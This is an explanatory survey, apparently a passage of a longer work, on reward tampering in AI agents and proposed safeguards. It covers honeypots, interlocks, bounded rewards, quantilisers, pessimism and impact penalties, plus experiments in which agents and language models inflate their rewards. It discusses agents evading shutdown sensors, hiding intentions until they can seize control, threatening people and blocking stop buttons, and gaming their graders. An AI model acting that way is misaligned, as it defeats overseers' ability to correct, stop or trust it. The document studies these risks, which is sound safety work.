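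Suppose the reward H for pressing the button is 60,000 and the penalty around the button is 70,000. An agent that expects the sensors to detect it would lose 10,000 by pressing the button, so it stays away. An agent with a trick that evades the sensors 99.9% of the time expects 60,000 − 70 = 59,930 from pressing it. Using the same trick on the paperclip counter would earn at most 50,000 − 10,000 = 40,000. The agent therefore presses the button first, which in the real world shuts it down.

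*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described a related "trip wire", a vulnerability that designers plant so that they can stop any agent that exploits it. The paper warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid it. Holtman's agent has no reason to avoid the button even if it knows what the button does, because its planning world leaves out the shutdown. In that world, the agent presses the button, keeps the reward and continues operating.

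The honeypot can also catch an agent that underestimates the risk of detection, provided it does so equally in all three zones, because it will still try the button first. But the scheme assumes that the agent expects its trick to work at the button and lacks the resources to attack several zones at once. A trick that works only near the computer would bypass the honeypot.

The planner predicts its own future actions, so people can also check for trouble before it happens. Holtman suggests adding up the predicted probabilities of a breach or a button press over steps 50 to 500 of the plan. A safety system could alert people or shut the agent down if the sum passes a threshold.

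### An interlock on expected utility

Holtman's simpler interlock stops the agent whenever the expected utility of its best plan exceeds a limit, U_max. It is mainly meant to stop an agent whose power is growing too fast for people to oversee, but it also stops an agent that has found a promising way to tamper. Like the honeypot's shutdown, the interlock is absent from the planning world, so the agent has no direct incentive to disable it or to keep its expected utility below the limit.

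The interlock works best against absurdly large rewards. If U_max is 1,000 and tampering could yield 10^10000, even a one-in-a-billion chance of success puts the plan far over U_max. Capping the reward at M makes tampering harder for the interlock to detect. With M = 5,000, a tampering plan exceeds U_max only if its chance of success is above 2.2%, but the agent prefers tampering to honest work once that chance reaches 0.22%. Between the two, the agent would try to tamper and the interlock wouldn't stop it. Lowering U_max to 110 would close most of this gap, but would also stop the agent if its honest production rose by more than 10%.

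The interlock can only react to what the agent predicts, so it won't stop a plan that leads to tampering worth more than the agent expected. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes an alternative that deactivates an AI system if its actual score is much higher than expected. This doesn't depend on the agent's predictions, but it reacts only after the tampering has worked.

Some dangerous plans would also stay below the limit. Holtman imagines an agent that plans to threaten people into helping it make paperclips, and first blocks access to the emergency stop button to make its threats more effective. If the plan looks successful enough, its expected utility exceeds U_max and the agent stops before taking the first step. Otherwise, the agent has become unsafe. If the agent builds a second machine to help it, the interlock counts their combined output. But if that output passes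 the limit only after the second machine is running, the interlock stops only the first.

### Why a bounded agent may still guard its reward

An agent that already receives the maximum reward at every step can still make that reward last longer or make it more certain. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent may come to treat the reward signal itself as the goal, because no observation can rule out that goal. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as its reward.

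All the agent's past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which one determines the reward, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees. No reward can exceed 1, but the agent can always spend more energy protecting the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently powerful agent would leave no energy for people to survive on. This conclusion assumes that the agent plans far ahead and would win a conflict with humanity.

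How much an agent gains from this protection depends on its discount factor. Suppose the paperclip agent has already falsified its counter and receives 5,000 per step, but at each step there is a 0.1% chance that someone permanently restores the true reading and the agent's reward drops to 0. Its expected total is

5,000/(1 − 0.999γ)

With γ = 0.9, the agent's expected discounted reward is about 49,550. Removing the risk would add about 450, more than four times the value of all its honest work. But the agent would fight to remove the risk only if its chance of winning were above about 99%, since it would lose nearly all its future reward if it were defeated. With γ = 0.999, the total is about 2.5 million and removing the risk would double it, so a chance of just over 50% would be enough. The original paperclip agent would have started a fight even with a 1% chance of winning. A bounded agent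 that already has what it wants is more cautious, but less so as γ increases.

An agent could deceive people out of caution. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent planning to tamper would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to take control, because people might otherwise shut it down. Afterwards, it would want to secure its electricity and spare parts. The paper notes that an agent earns reward at every step by tampering, but only when it satisfies a request by working honestly.

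For the same reason, a cap equal to honest output may not remove the incentive to tamper. Suppose the paperclip machine breaks down 5% of the time, so honest work yields an average reward of 9.5 per step, and the cap is 10. With γ = 0.99, honest work is worth 950, while tampering that yields the maximum reward from the next step onward is worth 990. The agent tampers if it is more than 96% sure of success. Setting the cap a little below what the agent can reliably produce avoids this, but gives the agent no reason to produce more than the cap.

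### A bounded reward in trained agents

All these calculations describe planners that choose the best available plan. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a bounded reward protects an ordinary learning agent, and found that the bound can fail even when tampering isn't worth abandoning the task for. The agents learned in small grid environments with PPO, a widely used model-free method. In the main task, DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earns between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, depending on how quickly it gets there.

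The agent also has three "needs", which it relieves by seeing new views, picking up an object and opening or closing the door. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slowly. The sum of their squares, called the drive, starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and at each step the agent earns the amount by which the drive falls. If D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on are the successive values of the drive, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

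The drive is never negative, so this reward can't total more than 0.75, and discounting doesn't change the limit. Metoyer then gave some agents a tamper action that set all three needs to zero. The limit still holds because the action can't reduce the drive below zero, and the needs must grow before using it again can produce more reward.

An episode in which the agent fails the task therefore earns at most 0.75. Metoyer found a solution worth at least 1.46 in each of 200 sampled layouts. The best solutions tested used the tamper action once or twice and still reached the goal, so a planner with this reward would have solved the task.

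Metoyer counted a training run as successful if the agent reached the goal at least 90% of the time near the end. When the tamper action was available, 2 of 80 runs succeeded. Without it, 71 of 80 runs from the same random starting points did. In a second task, KeyCorridor, none of the 20 runs succeeded with the tamper action, and all 20 succeeded without it.

The failing agents in DoorKey usually reached the key (73–92% of episodes, depending on the setting) but seldom opened the door (14–17%). They acted almost randomly, yet kept their needs low and collected 93–96% of the 0.75 reward available. The bounded reward helped when agents couldn't tamper with it. In one DoorKey setting, all 20 runs succeeded with both the bounded and task rewards, 11 succeeded with the task reward alone, and only 1 succeeded once the tamper action was available.

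In that setting, Metoyer also tried charging the agent for each use of the tamper action:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

With a penalty of 0.1 per press, agents learned the task in all 20 runs, although more slowly than agents without the tamper action. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 would succeed. The penalty is small compared with the limit of 0.75, but agents that could tamper without a penalty pressed about 39 times per episode, which would add up to a penalty of 3.9. At 0.01 per press, the total would be only 0.39.

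Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random would take the tamper action about 91 times in a full episode, enough to collect most of the bounded reward without learning anything about the task. Tampering is rewarded immediately, while the agent rarely reaches the goal. PPO often rescales its learning signals within each batch of experience, so the frequent small rewards could obscure the occasional large one. The records partly fit this account. Almost all the failing agents had reached the goal at some point, but only 7 of 77 had partly learned to reach it before losing the ability.

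Agents without the tamper action sometimes failed in another way. When the needs grew quickly in DoorKey, many agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve one need. At one growth rate, 18 of 20 runs ended this way. This was a poor strategy even by the agent's own reward, because the other two needs stayed near their maximum. In KeyCorridor, agents started doing the same thing early in training, but nearly all of them later stopped.

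The experiments cover two small tasks and one learning method, PPO, with mostly fixed settings. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random behaviour, which could matter a great deal for agents that failed by acting almost randomly.

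## Choosing actions without always taking the highest score

Instead of capping rewards, designers could drop the rule that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Under a different rule, an agent might correctly predict that another action would earn a reward of 10^10000 and still make paperclips.

### Quantilisers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an agent called a quantiliser. It uses a baseline, which is a probability distribution over actions that its designers trust, such as the probability that a person would take each action. The quantiliser ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones, up to a fraction q of the baseline's total probability. It then draws one of these at random, weighted by the baseline. With q = 1, it imitates the baseline. As q shrinks, it approaches a maximiser that considers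 only actions the baseline might take.

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the baseline, and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a short proof that a quantiliser chooses any action a with probability at most D(a)/q. An action wholly inside the top fraction has a probability of exactly D(a)/q, and an action below it has a probability of 0. The action at the cut-off and those ranked above it have a combined baseline probability of at least q, so those above it have at least q − D(a). Dividing by q, the quantiliser chooses one of these higher-ranked actions with probability at least 1 − D(a)/q, which leaves at most D(a)/q for the action at the cut-off.

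Suppose a person in the paperclip agent's position would enter the huge reward function once in a million choices. This action ranks first, so a quantiliser with q = 0.01 takes it with probability 0.000001/0.01, or once in 10,000 choices. A larger reward wouldn't change this figure, because the quantiliser uses scores only to rank actions. The same limit applies to actions that rank first only because the agent overestimates them. The agent enters the function more often when q is smaller, once in 100 choices at q = 0.0001 and every time at q = 0.000001.

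The bound also limits harms that nobody has thought to describe. According to the institute's announcement, *New paper*, the expected harm from relying on a quantiliser with q = 0.1 is at most 10 times that of relying on the baseline, and with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. All the harm might come from one action, so a rule with this guarantee can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the baseline does. The best such rule raises the highest-scoring actions to that limit.

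A commenter on the forum post *Explained simply: quantilizers* considers this theorem more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy, which the KL penalty in RLHF already encourages. A KL penalty and a quantiliser limit rare actions very differently. In the earlier Pareto example, a new model gave extreme answers 100,000 times as often as the original at a KL divergence of only 0.001. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 could make them at most 100 times as likely. Best-of-N has a similar limit, since it can only return one of its N samples and so makes any answer at most N times as likely.

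### Where the bound is too weak

With a one in 10,000 chance per choice, the quantiliser has a 63% chance of entering the huge function at least once in 10,000 independent choices, compared with 1% for the baseline.

Quantilisers can protect less well against harm that takes several steps. Suppose entering the function takes ten keystrokes, and the baseline makes each with probability 0.1. The baseline completes the sequence once in 10 billion attempts. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that chooses each keystroke separately may make all ten with certainty, as long as each ranks first because it brings the reward closer.

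Designers can avoid this by having the agent quantilise once, over whole plans, so that the sequence is at most ten times as likely as under the baseline. But the agent then loses most of the benefit of choosing. Suppose the baseline's output at each step is normally distributed, with an average of 8 paperclips and a standard deviation of 2. The best 1% of single steps average 13.3 paperclips. If a plan has 10,000 independent steps, the best 1% of plans average only 8.05 per step, because good and bad luck nearly cancel within each plan.

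A quantiliser's safety also depends on its baseline distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to drawing an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. A random draw is probably safe even if nobody can be sure that any particular apple is good. But designers need a baseline they can trust, and the paper leaves open where to get one. A baseline copied from people includes whatever harm people do, and the quantiliser may multiply that harm by 1/q.

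A baseline can also look safe only because its large harms and large benefits cancel. To analyse this, Carey splits an agent's true performance into an explicit reward, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward, which it doesn't. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions have an implicit reward of +1,000 and half have −1,000. The average is 0, but the actions with the highest explicit reward might all come from the harmful half. Carey proves that quantilising gives the best guarantee when the implicit reward has an upper limit. If it has only a lower limit, either imitation or maximisation gives a better guarantee than quantilising. If it has neither limit, only imitation gives a guarantee.

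Carey also tested trained quantilisers on three tasks with flawed rewards, using recordings of people playing as the baseline. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley but earned reward for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise the flawed reward exploited it in all three tasks and did badly on the true measure. The quantilisers did better than these agents, but only the hopping robot with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation. The quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where a theoretical guarantee applied.

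*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that limiting how much an agent optimises would probably be a poor tradeoff, because it restricts the agent's planning everywhere, including where the reward is correct. This seems right for tasks where skill matters and the baseline is mediocre, but less convincing where one bad action could do more harm than all the lost performance.

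### Acting on a corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) makes a different case for quantilising, one that doesn't need a human baseline. In the paper's model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. For example, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor so that it reads 1. The paper measures an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the environment.

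Without further assumptions, no agent can do well in every possible world. For every world with true reward R, there is a mirror world with true reward 1 − R, where a different corruption function produces exactly the same observations, so the agent acts the same in both. If it earns a true reward of 80 over 100 steps in one world, it earns 20 in the other. From this, Everitt and colleagues prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The robot might avoid the shower and bake cakes, but its observations would be the same if the reward for cakes were the corrupt one.

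They then assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. An agent that maximises observed reward can still miss out on almost all the true reward by settling in a corrupt state. More surprisingly, an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward can fail in the same way. It can't learn which states are corrupt, so it settles in a state whose observed reward seems to indicate the highest true reward, and that state may be corrupt.

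A quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupt and δ is 0.968. Under the assumption about high rewards, at least about 32 states pass the threshold, and at most one of them is corrupt. The agent's average true reward is at least about 0.968 × 31/32, or 0.94, so its regret is at most about 0.06. The corrupt state could have an observed reward of 10^10000 without changing this result, because the agent would still be no more likely to pick it than any other state that passes the threshold.

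Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The goal tiles were worth 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs. The last column shows the average expected from choosing uniformly at random among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | Even draw |
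|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The quantilisers did about as well as a uniform random draw when there were several goal tiles, but much worse with one goal tile and δ = 0.8. Results varied widely between runs because a quantiliser that drew the corrupt tile earned almost nothing.

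Softmax Q-learning also chooses randomly, but among actions rather than states. If one action leads to a good state and a hundred lead to the corrupt one, a random action usually leads to the corrupt state. Choosing randomly among states avoids this. In most environments, however, an agent can't stay in one good state, so it has to choose randomly among policies that collect reward from different places. Everitt and colleagues give a rule for this, but its guarantee can be weak, and they consider it unsuitable for practical use because the agent must first evaluate every policy.

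Better information can remove the need for randomness. The robot could check the shower's reward by asking a person in the kitchen, but not if it can observe that reward only from inside the shower. If at most m states are corrupt and the agent can observe a state's reward from more than 2m states, a majority vote gives the true value. One observation from a state known not to be corrupt is also enough. Everitt and colleagues think that stories about human values, or careful evaluations by a supervisor in the lab, could meet these conditions. Watching a person act may not, because it mostly gives information about states close to the current one.

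### Accepting enough, or aiming for a target

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. The forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of an agent with a target of nine paperclips, which meets its target once it is 90% sure it has built ten.

With a threshold of 15, the paperclip agent can accept either making paperclips, worth 19 over two steps, or entering the huge function, worth 9 × 10^9999. The rule sets only a minimum, so the choice may depend on which plan the agent considers first. Even a takeover with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success passes the threshold easily. A satisficer might also build a maximiser to do its work, since that is an effective way to reach almost any threshold. A quantiliser could do the same, but at most 1/q times as often as its baseline would.

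Some learning agents with targets still maximise. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, from December 2024, describes an agent whose "aspiration level" controls how much it explores. Once an action's estimated value exceeds that level, the agent stops exploring and keeps choosing the action with the highest value. If it has already learned that tampering has the highest value, the target does not stop it from tampering.

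In a more promising design, described in the forum post *Aspiration-based designs 2*, the agent tries to make its expected total equal to a chosen target, so overshooting it is no better than falling short. With a target of 15, the paperclip agent could make paperclips with probability 15/19, or about 79%, and otherwise do nothing. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the approach to several measures.

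If no action is worth less than 0, an agent with an expected total of 15 can take an action worth H with probability at most 15/H. This limit falls as the reward grows, whereas a huge reward usually makes an agent more likely to pursue it. For the huge function, the limit is about 2 × 10^-9999.

The protection disappears if huge losses are also possible. Suppose the agent could also enter a function that returns −10^10000. It could make paperclips 79% of the time and split the rest evenly between the two huge functions, whose values would cancel. Its expected total would still be 15, but it would tamper with the terminal about a fifth of the time. A modest target also doesn't rule out harmful methods, so designers would need other safety criteria for choosing among the plans that meet it.

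### Planning for the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is unsure how its world works. The agent ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most likely ones, stopping once their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. In this theory, rewards lie between 0 and 1.

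Suppose the paperclip agent puts 95% of its belief in two models. In one, reward is whatever number the terminal produces, and in the other, it is how satisfied the operators are. The agent spreads the remaining 5% over other models.

| | Terminal model (60%) | Satisfaction model (35%) | Weighted sum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| Take over the terminal | 1 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.05 |

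An agent that maximises the weighted sum takes over the terminal. With β = 0.9, the pessimistic agent considers both models and makes paperclips, but with β = 0.5 it considers only the terminal model and takes over. An ordinary agent might also try a takeover just to learn which model is correct, but the pessimistic agent has no reason to. Cohen and Hutter offer this account of tampering as an informal argument and warn that reassuring arguments need more rigour than worrying ones.

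They prove that, for any event the agent's models can detect within their computing limits, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof imagines a copy of the true world model in which all reward drops to 0 forever once the event occurs. Until then, the copy makes exactly the same predictions as the true model, so no evidence can count against it. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the copy in its set, every plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then picks another plan, or asks for help if every plan scores 0. The chance that it ever causes the event first is at most

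(1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the true model's initial probability and c is the copy's probability relative to it. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping this chance below 1% requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Letting a mentor choose the agent's early actions can help, because the agent then starts with more evidence for the true model.

The agent needs a mentor throughout, because extreme caution would otherwise stop it from learning. At each step, it samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. If the mentor's behaviour looks sufficiently better than the agent's own worst-case value, the agent lets the mentor act. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. In one example, the agent outperforms a mentor who tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.5, because it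 learns to pick the better option more than half the time.

The mentor has to be safe, because the guarantee doesn't cover the mentor's actions. If the mentor enters a huge reward function once, the theorem no longer prevents the agent from repeating it, because the event now has a precedent. The theorem also assumes that the agent's models include the true world. The performance results hold only in the long run, and the agent is computationally intractable except with very simple models. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which a more extreme form of pessimism, planning for the worst possible outcome, did more harm than good.

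### Charging for impact

An impact penalty makes the agent pay for changing its situation. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues developed, measures change by what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. The designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent estimates how well it could do on each one after an action, compared with after doing nothing. Its adjusted reward is

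R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / scale

Qᵢ is the best discounted total the agent could achieve under auxiliary function i, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary functions needn't describe what people value. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), randomly generated ones were enough in small grid worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that the penalty counts gains as well as losses in ability, which helps avoid giving the agent a reason to preserve particular abilities.

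An unbounded reward can outweigh the penalty. The theory in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) uses finitely many states, actions and auxiliary functions, so the penalty has a maximum. Suppose there are five auxiliary functions, each with totals between 0 and 10, and the agent could achieve 5 on each after doing nothing. If the scale is the sum of those values, 25, the penalty for any action is at most λ. A reward of 10^10000 far exceeds that maximum for any ordinary λ. The actual penalty might be far lower, because typing a new function into a terminal hardly changes what the agent could physically achieve.

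If reward is capped, a large enough penalty can deter tampering, but it can also discourage honest work. With Holtman's cap of 5,000 per step, successful tampering is worth 45,000 and honest work is worth 100. If tampering incurs the full penalty once, the penalty weight λ must be about 44,900 to deter it. With λ that high, an honest step that earns 10 is worth taking only if it incurs less than 0.03% of the maximum penalty.

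Adding the agent's own reward function to the auxiliary set, without the scaling, would make the penalty grow with the reward, but it still wouldn't get the agent to make paperclips. Compared with doing nothing for a step, making paperclips changes the agent's best achievable total by 10, so the penalty cancels the reward once λ reaches 1. Entering the huge function a step earlier changes that total by 9 × 10^9999, but the takeover yields a total reward of 9 × 10^10000, so λ must exceed 10 to deter it. The agent therefore takes over the terminal when λ is below 10 and does nothing when λ is above 10.

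*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes adjusting λ while the system runs, which gives guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. These guarantees are useful for errors people can observe and recover from, but less useful against a takeover, which might need to happen only once.

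## Whether trained AI systems seek inflated rewards

An impact penalty, like most of the remedies so far, is meant for an agent that calculates its expected reward before acting. Today's leading AI agents are language models, which generally don't choose their actions this way. Developers first train a neural network to predict text, then refine it with reinforcement learning. Like the CoastRunners agent, the finished model usually runs without a reward function. Researchers disagree about whether such a model could still come to pursue reward for its own sake.

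### What reward does during training

One of the simplest ways to train a network with rewards is a method called REINFORCE. After each action, it changes the network's parameters by

step size × (reward − baseline) × direction

The baseline is typically an average of recent rewards, and the direction is the parameter change that would make the action just taken more likely. An action becomes more likely if it earns more than the baseline and less likely if it earns less. The reward determines how far the parameters move, but the network doesn't need to receive it as an input or predict it.

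Suppose someone trains a paperclip agent in this way. At each step, it almost always makes 10 paperclips, but it has a one-in-a-billion chance of entering the function that returns 10^10000. The huge reward dominates the update averaged over all the actions the agent might take, because 10^-9 × 10^10000 is vastly more than 10. The same product of probability and size determines the planner's choice. But unlike the planner, the trained agent learns only from actions it takes, so it would make paperclips for about a billion steps, on average, before the huge reward affected it.

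In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022), one of the researchers behind attainable utility preservation, argued from this mechanism that reward probably won't be a trained agent's main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. In one example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processing that led to this, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The AI later learns what the button does. Pressing it would make the AI more likely to press it again, but training has never strengthened a concern for button presses, so Turner sees no reason for the AI to press it.

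Turner rejects the common argument that training should produce agents that aim for reward because it selects for agents that earn a lot of it. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected for organisms that pass on their genes but didn't produce people who aim to pass on as many as possible. Training also selects for everything that goes along with reward. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects all do equally well.

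Turner adds that an AI that already cares about putting away rubbish has a reason not to press the button. It can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about something else, and the rubbish would stay where it is. Everitt and colleagues' grid agent avoided the user for a similar reason.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would quickly destroy itself. If the theorems applied to people, anyone would eventually cross the world to take cocaine, as long as the drug was rewarding enough.

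In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Turner also accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, because it is defined as a reward maximiser. Holtman's paperclip agent is also defined that way, so the two theories don't contradict each other. The dispute is about whether capable trained systems will come to behave like planners that maximise reward.

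### Why a capable agent might investigate its reward

Cohen and colleagues argue that they will. Their agent, described earlier, experiments to find out whether its reward follows the number on a box or the number its camera sees. The conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of its reward, with disastrous results for people, rests on six assumptions:

- The agent can think of explanations for what it observes at least as well as a person can.
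- When it is uncertain, it weighs the costs and benefits of finding out more, and acts accordingly.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation of its reward that the designers intended.
- It can test the competing explanations without losing much reward.
- Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of its reward.
- It would beat people in a contest that it is possible to win.

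Turner's argument challenges the first and third. An agent that doesn't aim for reward might never form hypotheses about where reward comes from. Cohen responds in a forum essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, granting that an agent could earn superhuman reward at chess simply by trying to win. But if developers keep putting an agent into unfamiliar video games and let it play each one 50 times, it can't know in advance what counts as success. It has to watch the score, work out what raises it, and do that, which Cohen calls deliberately optimising reward. Cohen argues that once an agent has learned this strategy for games, it should at least consider using it elsewhere, where it would also work.

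In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that the argument doesn't depend on the agent thinking about "reward" as such. An agent playing a Mario game might treat the score on the screen as the only thing that matters, which would give it a reason to interfere with its view of the score. A chatbot that aims to hear its user say "perfect, that's great" could likewise interfere with what its microphone picks up. In both cases, the agent keeps learning about its goal from a signal carried by a physical device.

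Cohen also considers evolution a poor comparison. Evolution is slow and can test traits only on real lives, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to a world with sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can also test policies in imagined situations and correct a policy that would miss a new source of reward.

The video game argument is convincing for an agent that must learn its goal from feedback while it works. It is weaker for a model that receives no reward after training, although such a model may still see test results or users' comments, which can serve the same purpose. The argument also holds only if training finds policies that investigate their situation rationally. In the forum essay, Cohen estimates how likely each assumption is to fail, deliberately erring on the optimistic side. Cohen considers the second assumption the most likely to fail, with a 40% chance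 that it fails for at least 40% of extremely advanced agents whose developers take no steps to avoid the problem.

### The best policy and the policy that training finds

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues consider an AI that people have rewarded for carrying out many kinds of request. A simple agent would associate reward with satisfying requests, but an agent that understood computers and machine learning might notice that a high number appeared in a memory location each time it succeeded. If it could write to that location itself, it would no longer need to satisfy anyone. Bengio and colleagues compare the AI to a bear cub that does tricks for fish but can take the fish out of the trainer's hand once it is full-grown.

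An agent that never tampered with its rewards during training, when people were watching closely, could still do so later. Bengio and colleagues argue that once it understood how its rewards were produced, it could reinterpret its past rewards and tamper when it got the chance. They describe tampering as the correct way to generalise from those rewards, because it yields the highest long-term reward.

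This argument combines a claim about which policy is best with a claim about which policy training produces. The first claim is mathematical. If an agent can secure maximum reward forever at little risk, the policy with the highest long-term reward will do so. It doesn't follow that training will produce that policy. Bengio and colleagues describe what a "smart reward-motivated agent" would conclude, but Turner disputes that training makes agents reward-motivated. Trained agents can also fall short of the best policy. Metoyer's grid agents tampered so much that they failed a task that the best policy for their own reward would have completed.

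Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously. Turner's original argument was partly that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, so other goals would form first. *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, a later post by Turner, withdraws this argument because language models learn about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Training could strengthen those ideas, or the model could imitate the AIs it has learned about.

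According to the post, a published result would also prove this prediction wrong if it showed a trained system choosing to get reward without doing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. The system would have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and have learned to do so from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so. None of the experiments and incidents described below meets all these conditions.

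### A landing controller that overflowed its simulator

Automated searches exploited extreme numbers long before language models existed. In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best-scoring programs, to design a system for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. The algorithm soon produced programs with nearly perfect scores, as Joel Lehman and colleagues describe in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). These programs applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which the scoring rule counted as an extremely gentle landing. In reality, such a force would have destroyed the aircraft.

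The enormous number in this case was a force, and it earned just a very good score. The algorithm tried many variants of the programs and kept the ones that scored well, so the exploit spread once a variant happened to trigger the overflow. The programs didn't predict the overflow or plan to cause it. A search can therefore exploit faulty arithmetic even if nothing in the system represents a reward or looks for a larger one.

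### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when a model can set its own reward. They used REINFORCE to train two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Africa and Ting compared three conditions:

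| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What determines its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade |

Grades and rewards ranged from 0 to 1. Africa and Ting first proved that an ideal agent would manipulate the measurement if doing so always earned a reward of 1 and honest work earned at most r on average, with r below 1. The agent would give up at least 1 − r with each honest step, whatever its discount factor. If r were 0.9, for example, it would give up at least 0.1. Manipulation can therefore be the best policy even when the maximum reward is small.

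The trained models mostly behaved as this predicts. When Llama's own grades determined its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Accuracy here measures how closely the wording matches a reference summary, so even a good summary can score low. Mistral also inflated its grades, but still got 75% of the arithmetic right.

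The incentive caused only part of the inflation. On summaries, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and by about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where a high grade earned them nothing. The incentive therefore added about 0.37. On film reviews, the gap was about 0.20 with the incentive and close to zero or negative without it.

The comparison gives good evidence that letting a model's grades determine its reward causes it to inflate them. But it doesn't settle the dispute about goals. REINFORCE makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely, and here high grades earned a high reward, so the models could learn to write them without knowing what they were for. Africa and Ting didn't test whether a model trained this way would look for other ways to raise its reward. They warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades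 don't affect reward, for example to influence whether people deploy the models.

### From gaming a task to altering the grader

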